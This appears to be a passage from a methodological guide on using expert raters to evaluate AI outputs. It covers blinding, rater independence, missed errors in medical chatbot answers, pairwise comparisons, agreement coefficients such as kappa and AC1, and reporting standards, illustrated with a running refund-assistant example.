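Hiding the source takes more than removing names. Patwardhan and colleagues cleaned the filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. They didn't edit the style because that would have changed the work under review. Evaluators who can't remove such clues can at least measure how much they reveal by asking raters to guess the source, as Abaluck and colleagues did in Nigeria.

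Transcripts with settled labels can test whether experts are paying attention, but only if they look like all the others. Timing is a weaker test. Feng and colleagues excluded 18 ratings that physicians had submitted in under 10 seconds, but this would not have caught a physician who waited a minute and then clicked at random.

### How raters lose their independence

If the shop's software displays a model's suggested label beside each transcript to save time, a specialist who is unsure about a case will tend to accept that label. The model then appears to agree with the specialist more often, although it has not improved.

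The shop can measure how much the model's suggestion affects the specialist's labels by hiding it on a random half of the transcripts. If the specialist matches the model on 95% of transcripts with the suggestion visible and 82% with it hidden, the suggestion accounts for about 13 points of the agreement. This difference doesn't show whether the specialist followed wrong suggestions or used correct ones to catch things they had missed. To find out, the shop can attach wrong suggestions to some transcripts with settled labels and count how often the specialist follows them. A simpler safeguard is to have the specialist record a label before seeing the suggestion, and to keep that label even if the specialist then changes it.

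Discussion has a similar effect. If the two specialists agree not to count refunds on day 15 as failures, their labels on those transcripts record one opinion twice. Their agreement will be high, but someone who wasn't part of the discussion may label the same transcripts differently. The specialists should discuss cases during the pilot, when the shop can still change the rule, or after both have recorded their labels.

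The people who built the assistant also make poor raters, even if they are honest, because they know what a vague sentence was supposed to mean and customers don't. If nobody else has the expertise, the shop can pair a developer with an outsider and check whether the developer's labels are consistently more lenient.

### Errors that single readers miss

A rater who labels a long answer has to find the errors before judging them. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, trained their raters with an example that advised freezing pork for 6 days at 20°F, 12 days at 10°F or 20 days at 5°F to kill a parasite. Each line looks reasonable alone, so a rater has to compare them to notice that the times get longer as the temperature drops, when they should get shorter.

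Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of them, the prompt told the chatbot to slip in a factual error. They split each answer at its line breaks into sections, about eight per answer, and labelled the sections in stages:

1. **First pass.** Eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers shared the work. They rated the accuracy of each whole answer, then marked errors section by section. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew.
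2. **Model judge.** GPT-5 read the sections that contained claims and flagged possible errors, with a short reason for each.
3. **Selection.** Cecil and Freedman picked 834 sections with some sign of an error. First-pass raters disagreed with each other on 402 of these, and only GPT-5 had flagged another 389. In 35, everyone had missed an error that the prompt should have produced. In the last 8, first-pass raters had found an error and GPT-5 hadn't.
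4. **Adjudication.** Doctors from a pool of general practitioners judged all 834 sections from their own knowledge. Fact-checkers judged the same sections by searching for published evidence. Most sections had one adjudicator of each kind. Both kinds gave a first verdict before reading the comments from the first-pass raters and GPT-5.

Two or more first-pass raters read each of 1,741 sections with claims. They were unanimous on 1,339, but in 1,333 of those they agreed that nothing was wrong.

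The doctors found errors in 692 of the 834 selected sections, and the fact-checkers in 596. Cecil and Freedman made two reference sets by combining each group's verdicts with the sections on which the first pass was unanimous. First-pass raters missed errors far more often than they marked false ones. A single first-pass reading caught 21% of the errors in the doctors' set and 20% of those in the fact-checkers' set. When a first-pass rater did mark an error, it was also an error in the doctors' set 87% of the time and in the fact-checkers' set 75% of the time.

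Medical training did not prevent this. Measured against the doctors' version, sensitivity was 12% for the medical professionals, 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The ranking is uncertain because the groups read different sections, but having to look things up may have helped more than a medical background.

A majority vote would make the problem worse. If three raters each had an independent 21% chance of catching an error, at least one would catch it 51% of the time, but two or more would catch it only 11% of the time, so a majority vote would miss more errors than a single rater. These figures are rough because some errors are harder to spot than others. When raters are searching for errors, a flag from any one of them should be enough to send a section to an adjudicator.

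Ratings of whole answers also missed errors. Most answers with at least three sections and a perfect average rating contained at least one section labelled as an error.

#### One detector, three references

GPT-5's sensitivity was far higher than that of a single first-pass reading, though it also missed errors that people had caught. How good it looks as an error detector depends on the reference:

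| Reference labels | Sections | GPT-5's flags that are correct | GPT-5's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sections where first-pass raters were unanimous | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
| The same, plus the doctors' verdicts | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| The same, plus the fact-checkers' verdicts | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

A hospital that had only the first row would reject GPT-5 for raising constant false alarms, although most of those alarms probably pointed to real errors that the raters had missed. The 83% in that row is weak evidence because it is based on six errors.

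The 90% figure is probably too high, because GPT-5's own flags partly determined which sections the adjudicators saw. Cecil and Freedman therefore ran GPT-5 again, along with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In these runs, 81% to 83% of flags were correct, and sensitivity was typically between 59% and 74%. These figures may be too low, because some of the new flags counted as false alarms could be real errors that no adjudicator has read.

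#### How far to trust the adjudicators

Adjudicators also often disagreed. Pairs of doctors gave the same verdict on 81% of the 114 sections they both read, and pairs of fact-checkers did so on 67% of 203. Chance-corrected agreement was very low in both groups, partly because errors were so common in the selected sections. Doctors and fact-checkers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When they disagreed, the doctor was about twice as likely to be the one who reported an error.

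The doctors' verdicts were not fully independent of the earlier labels either. The instructions told them that some earlier reviewers had found errors in each excerpt and others had not. The doctors reported errors in 65% of their judgements before reading the comments and in 85% afterwards. The follow-up question asked for a verdict "assuming the comments are correct", so the 20-point increase depends on comments that the doctors did not have to verify, about half of which GPT-5 had written. The 65% is still enough to show that the first pass missed many errors. Before seeing any comments, the doctors also said that 35% would hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

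Some of the apparent misses arose because the first-pass raters and the doctors had different instructions about references. Cecil and Freedman told the first-pass raters that they didn't need to check references, so a rater who ignored a fake one was following instructions. They told the doctors that a wrong or non-existent publication could count as a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that the doctors judged wrong had a comment about a citation.

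The 834 sections were also not a random sample, so the high share of errors among them is not the chatbots' error rate, and we don't know how often adjudicators would agree on ordinary sections. If raters and GPT-5 all overlooked an error that nobody had planted, the section counts as correct in every reference, so the true sensitivities could be even lower. The refund shop can check for such errors by sending its adjudicator both the disputed transcripts and a random sample of those that everyone passed.

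Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an existing set of expert-labelled chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that MedExpert's labels implied were correct, and medical adjudicators judged 51 of them (78%) to be wrong. Some errors may fall outside what MedExpert was meant to record, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus. Others seemed potentially harmful, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the test.

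### Comparing two outputs

An evaluator can show an expert two outputs and ask which is better, instead of asking whether a single output is a failure. Feng and colleagues argue that this works better than scoring with a rubric, because whoever writes a rubric has to decide in advance what makes an answer good. That is an advantage for ranking models, but an expert's preference doesn't establish whether either output is a failure.

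Suppose two refund assistants both grant the refund in transcript 57 even though the policy forbids it, one warmly and the other curtly. The specialist comparing the two prefers the warm reply, but both are failures. If both assistants had correctly refused, the specialist would still prefer the warm reply, although both would be acceptable.

GDPval shows how large the difference can be. Experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which, and either chose one or called a tie. To calculate agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict H as 1 if the expert preferred the model, 0 if the expert preferred the human, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is the average of

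1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between experts was 71%. Two experts who chose by coin toss and never called a tie would score 50%, so even experienced professionals often disagreed.

Patwardhan and colleagues then asked other experts to grade the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the human's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the experts judged the model's work better after all. In nearly half, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's.

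If a model lost 60 comparisons out of 100 and its losses followed this pattern, only about 17 of the 60 losing outputs would be unfit for use. Its overall failure rate could be higher than 17%, because nobody would have graded the 40 outputs that won or tied. Some of those might also be unusable, if the human's work was just as bad.

Experts' reasons for their choices don't fill this gap. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the written reasons and found factual errors behind about 2% of GPT-5's results. This figure includes only errors that an expert noticed and gave as a reason for preferring the other work.

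#### Doctors comparing clinical tools

Feng and colleagues used real questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. For each question, a physician saw answers from two of four systems (OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), in random order and with the vendors' names hidden. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons, rating accuracy, clinical usefulness, completeness and two aspects of sourcing separately. Physicians who rated the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time.

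OpenEvidence came first on all five. On accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and emailed the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. It still led among physicians without accounts, but by less, so familiarity probably explains only part of its lead.

Even the accuracy result is not an error rate. When physicians compared Gemini and Claude on accuracy, they preferred Gemini 28.5% of the time and Claude 26.4%. The other 45% were ties, which could mean that both answers were right or that both were wrong. Every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer, so physicians may have been rewarding answers that covered more. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. Physicians also spent a median of only 127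 seconds on each submission, and the low sensitivity of Cecil and Freedman's first-pass raters suggests that such quick readings would miss many factual errors.

#### GDPval without the experts

A model's win rate also depends on the quality of the work it is compared with. If the professionals in GDPval had done better work, every model's win rate would have been lower, even with the same outputs. A 2026 conference poster for GDPval reports that the top model wins or ties about 74% of its comparisons with professionals, up from 47.6% for the best model in the original paper.

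Many recent "GDPval" scores involve no human experts. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis describes its current adaptation, GDPval-AA v2.1, in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A panel of AI models compares the outputs, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. OpenAI's July launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that OpenAI's best new model scored 1,748 on an earlier version of this test and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760. By these ratings the two models are about equally good, but the ratings don't measure how often either produces work that nobody could use.

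Artificial Analysis uses both kinds of judgement in another test, AA-Briefcase. Model judges apply pass-or-fail checks to each piece of work and compare pairs of outputs on analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis also converts the pass rates into Elo ratings for the headline score, so readers who want a failure rate have to look for the original pass rates.

The refund shop can collect both kinds of judgement from one reading. The specialist labels each reply under version 1.0 and then says which is better. The labels should come first, because a bad reply can look acceptable beside a worse one.

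## Measuring and reporting agreement between raters

In January, the shop's two policy specialists independently label 200 new transcripts under version 1.0 of the refund rule. The shop then switches to a better assistant, and the specialists label another 200 transcripts in June.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Both specialists say failure | 20 | 2 |
| Only specialist A says failure | 10 | 10 |
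| Only specialist B says failure | 10 | 10 |
| Both say acceptable | 160 | 178 |
| **Total** | 200 | 200 |

The specialists agreed on 180 transcripts in each month, so raw agreement is 90% both times. But the June labels are much less useful for identifying which refunds went wrong, because the specialists agreed on only two of the 22 transcripts that at least one of them marked as failures.

Calculating agreement separately for each label makes the difference visible. If both raters say failure on *a* transcripts, and exactly one of them does on *b*, then

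agreement on failures = 2a / (2a + b)

This gives 40/60 (0.67) in January and 4/24 (0.17) in June. If we pick one of the specialists' June failure labels at random, there is a one-in-six chance that the other specialist also labelled that transcript a failure. The same formula for acceptable transcripts gives 320/340 (0.94) in January and 356/376 (0.95) in June.

### Kappa and agreement by chance

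Two raters who mark nearly everything acceptable will often agree even if they never read the transcripts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement between two raters with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what the raters would reach if each kept their own failure rate but handed out the labels at random. In January each specialist marked 30 of 200 transcripts as failures, or 15%. They would both say failure by chance on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of transcripts and both say acceptable on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, which makes 74.5% in total. So

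κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255 = 0.61

In June each specialist marked 12 transcripts as failures, or 6%. Expected agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.8872, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0128 / 0.1128 = 0.11

A negative kappa means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance. If both raters pass every transcript, expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. As Jarmak points out, kappa is then undefined, not perfect.

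### The dispute over rare failures

Kappa falls from 0.61 to 0.11 even though the raters agreed on just as many transcripts, which many researchers find absurd. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes this as one of two paradoxes of kappa. The other is that kappa can be higher when the raters differ more in how often they use a label. *Inter-Rater Reliability* (Gwet, 2002) gives an example of two pairs of raters who each agree on 60 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.13 for the pair whose raters find the trait in 60 and 70 cases, and 0.26 for the pair whose raters find it in 60 and 30.

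Gwet proposed a different correction, called AC1. It assumes that raters are sure about some items and toss a coin on the rest, so that chance agreement arises only where someone guesses. Gwet treats an even split between the labels as a sign of guessing, and a lopsided split as a sign that the raters mostly knew the answer. If π is the average share of items that the raters mark as failures, then

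AC1 = (observed agreement − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

For January, γ = 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255, and AC1 = 0.645 / 0.745 = 0.87. For June, γ = 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, and AC1 = 0.7872 / 0.8872 = 0.89.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on acceptable transcripts | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on failures | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.11 |
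| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Gwet's best argument is that accurate raters should get a high score whether the trait is common or rare. Two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% agree on 82% of items whatever the prevalence. But their kappa falls from 0.64 when half of the items are positive to 0.39 when 10% are and 0.07 when 1% are. Over the same range, their AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.74 and then 0.78.

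Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1's baseline, γ. If two raters have the same failure rate and label at random, γ is the probability that they *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which shrinks as failures become rare, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. Vach and Gerke describe the pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 as "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

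Each specialist labelled 12 of the June transcripts as failures, so they could disagree on at most 24 and had to agree on at least 88%. In the worst case, where they never marked the same transcript as a failure, kappa would be −0.06 but AC1 would still be 0.86.

Two specialists whose accuracy stayed the same could have produced both columns of the table. Suppose each catches 95% of failures and passes 95% of acceptable transcripts, and their errors are independent. If January had 22 true failures and June had two, they would on average produce almost exactly the counts above. Gwet is therefore right that a drop in kappa doesn't have to mean that the raters got worse. But the low kappa is a fair warning about the June labels, because only 16% of each specialist's failure labels would be correct that month, compared with about 70% in January.

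Health researchers call this the difference between agreement and reliability. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (2026) defines agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical, and reliability as the ability to distinguish between the subjects being rated. In June, the specialists agreed well but could hardly distinguish failures from acceptable transcripts.

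AC1 is a poor main measure of agreement on failure labels because it can be high even when the raters never label the same output a failure. Kappa is safer, but Jarmak warns against comparing kappas from sets with different prevalence, so the shop can't conclude from kappas of 0.61 and 0.11 that its specialists became careless. Agreement on failures is easier to interpret but has the same limitation. If the four counts are reported, the choice of coefficient matters less, because readers can calculate every coefficient from them.

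### More raters, ordered grades and missing labels

Cohen's kappa is for two people who both label every item. If three specialists label each transcript, the shop can use Fleiss's kappa, which has the same form. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters that match on a transcript, averaged over all transcripts. If two specialists say failure and one says acceptable, one pair out of three matches. To get expected agreement, the shop pools everyone's labels, squares the share of each label and adds the squares. Because the labels are pooled, the three raters don't have to be the same people each time.

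Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing or the number of raters varies. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool differ. The January pool has 400 labels, of which 60 are failures and 340 are acceptable, so expected disagreement is 2 × 60 × 340 / (400 × 399) = 0.256. Observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.256 = 0.61. Alpha for June is 0.12. Alpha is therefore about as sensitive to prevalence as kappa.

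Some teams will want more than two labels, such as the grades "acceptable", "minor failure" and "serious failure". Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "acceptable" and "minor failure" the same as one between "acceptable" and "serious failure". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the grades, then compares the total penalty with the total expected by chance. A two-step disagreement gets twice the penalty of a one-step disagreement with linear weights, and four times the penalty with quadratic weights. Krippendorff's alpha can also use distances. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on testing AI, notes that unweighted kappa understates agreement on ordered grades.

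Weighting can also hide the most important disagreements. Disagreements between "acceptable" and "minor failure" get the smallest penalty, even though that choice determines whether an output counts towards the failure rate. Teams that use grades should therefore also merge the two failure grades and report agreement on failure versus acceptable.

| Who labels, and how | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
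| The same two raters label every item, with unordered labels | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two raters label every item, with ordered grades | Weighted kappa |
| Each item has the same number of raters (three or more), with unordered labels | Fleiss's kappa |
| Three or more raters use ordered grades | Krippendorff's alpha with ordered distances |
| Labels are missing, or the number of raters varies | Krippendorff's alpha |

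AC1 also suits unordered labels from two or more raters, but reports should give it alongside the raters' agreement on failures. If one of two raters is the reference, sensitivity and specificity are more informative than any of these coefficients because they separate missed failures from false alarms.

Caban, who gives a similar table, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected statistic. Another 11 used a coefficient that didn't fit their design, such as unweighted kappa for ordered grades, or Cohen's kappa averaged over pairs of annotators from a changing pool. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate mistakes, and some of them score agents with a fixed program or don't rate anything, so 47% is not an estimate for the whole field.

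### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often translate a kappa into words from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch offered their scale as a useful guideline but acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives Altman's 1991 version, which replaces "substantial" with "good" and "slight" with "poor".

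January's kappa of 0.61 barely counts as "substantial". If specialist B had passed one of the 20 transcripts that both specialists marked as failures, kappa would have been 0.58, which counts as "moderate".

The word used to describe agreement can also depend on the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a 2013 study that Gwet co-wrote, two clinicians diagnosed the same patients with or without a personality disorder. Their kappa was 0.565, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, and their AC1 was 0.757, which Gwet and his colleagues call "substantial". On the same scale, the shop's June labels would be "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1, because Landis and Koch made it for kappa and AC1 is nearly always higher.

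Krippendorff's thresholds come from guidance on content analysis, in which people code texts by written rules. He asks for an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and treats 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones. Caban builds on these numbers and proposes 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety and bias ratings, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is released. Stricter thresholds make sense when more is at stake, but Caban does not show that labels with agreement just above these thresholds lead to better decisions than labels with agreement just below them.

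Even for a simple decision, a threshold on kappa can reject labels that are good enough and accept labels that aren't. Take the shop's launch limit of 15% failures, and suppose the specialists are right wherever they agree. In January, when kappa was 0.61, they agreed on 20 failures and disputed another 20 transcripts. The failure rate is therefore between 10% and 20%, and the shop can't decide until someone settles the disputes. In June, kappa was only 0.11, but the failure rate is between 1% and 11%, so the assistant passes however the disputes are settled.

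No coefficient can test the assumption that the specialists are right when they agree. The June counts would fit two accurate specialists and two true failures, but they would fit equally well if there were 72 true failures and each specialist caught one in six of them and never raised a false alarm. On average, both would catch two, each would catch another ten alone, and both would miss 50. The true failure rate would then be 36%, and the assistant should not launch. Such a low detection rate is plausible, since a single first-pass reading in Cecil and Freedman's study caught only about a fifth of the errors. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to examine more closely the transcripts that both specialists passed.

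Thresholds are more useful during a pilot, when low agreement is a reason to look at the disputes and revise the rule. Jarmak cites a project in which six annotators repeated this process until their kappa reached 0.88, and only then tested an automated annotator. The target still has to account for prevalence, because a team whose pilot contains very few failures could keep revising a good rule without ever reaching 0.80.

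### Intervals and clustered items

The 200 transcripts are a sample, and another 200 would give different coefficients. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how different they could be.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 (0.45 to 0.76) | 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.32) |
| Agreement on failures | 0.67 (0.51 to 0.80) | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.45) |

The kappa intervals use the standard large-sample formula, which is rough for June because the specialists agreed on only two failures. January's interval runs from "moderate" to well inside "substantial", so either label could be wrong.

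Most statistical software can calculate these intervals, and the bootstrap method works for any of the coefficients. The evaluator draws 200 transcripts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Both methods assume that the transcripts are independent of each other. That would be false if the shop had written 40 customer scenarios and run the assistant five times on each. If the specialists disagree about whether a coat with a missing button is faulty, they will probably disagree on all five runs of that scenario. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

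design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 200 transcripts then carry about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the interval for raw agreement widens from about 4 percentage points on either side of 90% to about 6. In the bootstrap, the evaluator would draw whole scenarios instead of single transcripts. Beesetty's comparisons of native speakers raise the same concern, because all the solutions come from eight underlying maths problems.

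These intervals also treat the two specialists as fixed. They estimate how well this pair would agree on other transcripts, not how well a different pair would agree if the shop hired one. Estimating that requires more raters.

Caban gives *WebArena Verified*, a corrected version of a test for AI agents that use websites, as an example of good practice. One annotator audited each task, and a second labelled every task again without seeing the first annotator's labels. The kappa was 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.85. It measures agreement about faults in the tasks, so it doesn't measure how well people agree on whether an agent succeeded.

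### A rater's agreement with themselves

Two experts may disagree because they hold different standards, or because each applies the same standard inconsistently. A team can find out by having each expert relabel a random sample of their own transcripts a few weeks later, in a new order and without the old labels.

In Saukkoriipi and colleagues' study, the oncologist gave the same label on 87.4% of questions when labelling them again after two months. A second oncologist who applied the same standard and wavered as much on the same questions would also match the first on only 87.4%. Because the two would already share a standard, discussion would not raise their agreement much, but clearer evidence or more time for each question might.

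Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found no data on self-agreement for the human labels in existing benchmarks of generated text. They measured self-agreement for three open-weight models acting as judges. Each model judged three times, with the same prompt and settings, whether news summaries were consistent with the original articles. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3.

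An obvious remedy is to turn off random sampling, so that the model always gives the same verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this and compared the verdicts with human labels, using balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity):

| Judge | One run, on average | Sampling turned off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
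| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Turning off sampling made the judges look consistent but slightly reduced their accuracy. Taking a majority vote of three runs helped a little, because some of the errors were random.

These models are old, and self-agreement also depends on the question. Caban had three newer models read each of the 55 surveyed papers five times and identify which agreement coefficient, if any, the paper reported. The models' stability across runs was 95% to 100%, but this task is easier because the answer is printed in the paper. The models also had to quote the sentence that supported each answer, and about one quotation in ten did not appear in the paper.

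Caban objects to using alpha or kappa for repeated runs of one model, because the design has no second rater. The calculation is still possible, and Haldar and Hockenmaier clearly label their results as self-agreement. The main risk is that readers will mistake three runs of one judge for three independent opinions. Reporting how often the verdict changed would be clearer. For example, on another task, where judges chose the better of two conversations or called a tie, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

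### What to report

Medical researchers published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) in 2011. The 15 items in the guidelines cover who the raters were, how the researchers chose the raters and cases, whether the ratings were independent, and how uncertain the results are. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the items and applies them to a study of how pathologists read biopsies.

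A report on the January transcripts could follow the same pattern (the details are invented):

| What to report | January |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 210 transcripts, drawn at random from all refund conversations that month |
| Exclusions | 7 labelled "cannot be judged" and 3 labelled "task is broken" |
| Raters | Two policy specialists, with four and nine years at the shop. Neither helped to build the assistant. Specialist A helped to write the refund rule. |
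| Conditions | Each read the transcript, the order record and version 1.0 of the rule, and saw no other labels. |
| Counts before adjudication | Both failure 20, only A 10, only B 10, both acceptable 160 |
| Agreement per label | Failures 0.67 (0.51 to 0.80), acceptable 0.94 |
| Chance-corrected agreement | Cohen's kappa 0.61 (0.45 to 0.76), because the same two people labelled everything |
| Self-agreement | After a month, A repeated 47 of 50 labels and B repeated 44 of 50. |
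| Final labels | Who settled the 20 disputes, what they saw, and how many they labelled failures |

The counts must be taken before adjudication, because people who have discussed a case will usually agree about it. Repeated rounds can also raise agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite SummEval, a benchmark of graded summaries, where agreement between experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Someone who saw only the second figure would think the task was much clearer than it is. If there are more than two labels, the report needs the full table of who chose what, since an average can hide a label with low agreement.

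Sampling matters because it sets the prevalence. Oster and colleagues deliberately included more borderline diagnoses than pathologists normally see, to study them better, and planned to adjust for this in the analysis. The shop could similarly include extra transcripts that look like failures. This would give a better estimate of agreement on failures, but the raw agreement and kappa would describe the enriched sample, not an ordinary month.

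GRRAS recommends reporting the raters' training and experience. A report should also state their ties to the authors, particularly when the authors are raters. Xia was one of two raters, and Caban was one of four, alongside three language models. Oster and colleagues suggest also explaining how the researchers arrived at the reference diagnosis.

It also helps to show how much the headline result depends on the rater. Caban judged that 80% of the surveyed papers used agreement statistics badly or not at all. The four raters did not agree closely on this (alpha 0.55), so Caban also gives the range of their separate estimates, 61% to 84%. The shop could similarly publish the failure rate according to each specialist.

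### A kappa of 1.00

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of deployed AI systems into six classes, such as infrastructure failures and safety and compliance failures. Bajaj labelled 50 incidents, 36 from public records and 14 made up from typical patterns. An engineer at Meta then independently labelled 20 of them and matched Bajaj on every one. The agreement expected by chance was 0.21, so kappa is (1 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 1.00. Bajaj calls this "strong evidence" that experts can apply the six classes consistently.

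The paper reports more than many do. The engineer saw the class definitions and incident descriptions but not Bajaj's labels. Bajaj gives the expected agreement, lists four borderline cases and discloses that the study cites a paper by the engineer.

The agreement figure lacks a confidence interval. If the true rate of agreement were 83%, two raters would still match on 20 incidents in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.83^20). The 95% interval for raw agreement therefore runs from 83% to 100%. A bootstrap would not show this uncertainty, because every sample drawn from 20 matches also has perfect agreement. With expected agreement held at 0.21, the lower limit corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79. That would still be good agreement, so the small sample is not a serious problem for the overall figure.

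The small sample is a bigger problem for the individual classes. It covered five of them, and an expected agreement of 0.21 implies about four incidents in each. Four matches out of four are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 40%. The collection has only made-up incidents for the sixth class, operational failures, and the sample wasn't drawn to cover it, so the result provides little evidence about that class.

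The engineer's tie to Bajaj is harder to assess. Bajaj states that the engineer finished the labelling before they discussed the paper's definitions, and nothing suggests otherwise. But people who write about the same subject and read each other's work may share assumptions missing from the written definitions. A rater from outside that group would better test whether the definitions are enough on their own.

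The incident descriptions could also explain some of the agreement. Bajaj wrote a simple program that classifies incidents by keywords in their titles and descriptions, and it matched the labels on 49 of the 50. Bajaj developed the keywords on the same incidents, so this score is not a fair test of the program, but the descriptions evidently contain strong hints about the class. Raters might agree less often if they read the original court documents and company reports instead of the same short summary.

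Finally, all 20 incidents were known failures, so the kappa measures whether two people sort failures into the same classes, not whether they would agree that an output is a failure. To test that, Bajaj would need to include cases where the system worked properly. A larger sample would also help, since 100 matches out of 100 would put the lower limit for raw agreement at 96%.

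## Why experts disagree and how a final label is set

The shop's two specialists disagreed on 20 of the 200 January transcripts, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. The shop should find out why they disagreed before deciding whether to ask a third person to settle all 20, because some disputes need a clearer rule or a missing document rather than another opinion.

### Four causes of disagreement

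| Cause | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Specialist A reads the delivery date as 12 January. The record says 2 January. | Correct the label. If one person slips often, offer training or more time. |
| Missing information | The customer mentions a photo of the damage, but the record doesn't include it. | Find the photo. If it is gone, use "cannot be judged". |
| Ambiguous rule | A coat has lost a button, and the policy doesn't say whether that makes it faulty. | Ask the policy's owner to decide, add the case to the rule and relabel similar transcripts. |
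| Difference of opinion | The assistant writes "as I have already explained twice". A finds this insulting and B finds it merely curt. | Keep both labels on file, and say whose judgement decides the final one. |

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes an earlier scheme with almost the same four causes. The scheme's developers found that differences of opinion were the main cause of disagreement when people labelled offensive language. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Their list of causes is similar but adds a fifth, the use of the wrong kind of rater. For example, a language model can't supply human preferences, however sensible its answers look.

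Mistaking one cause of disagreement for another can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated all low agreement as rater error and refused to pay large numbers of workers. Widespread disagreement is more likely to come from unclear instructions or inadequate data than from rater error, and new workers would have had the same trouble.

The repeat labels the shop collected after a month help identify slips, since a specialist is unlikely to make the same slip twice on the same transcript. If both specialists repeat their original labels, their disagreement is more likely to come from the rule or a difference of opinion. Few researchers collect repeat labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported how well raters agreed with their own earlier labels.

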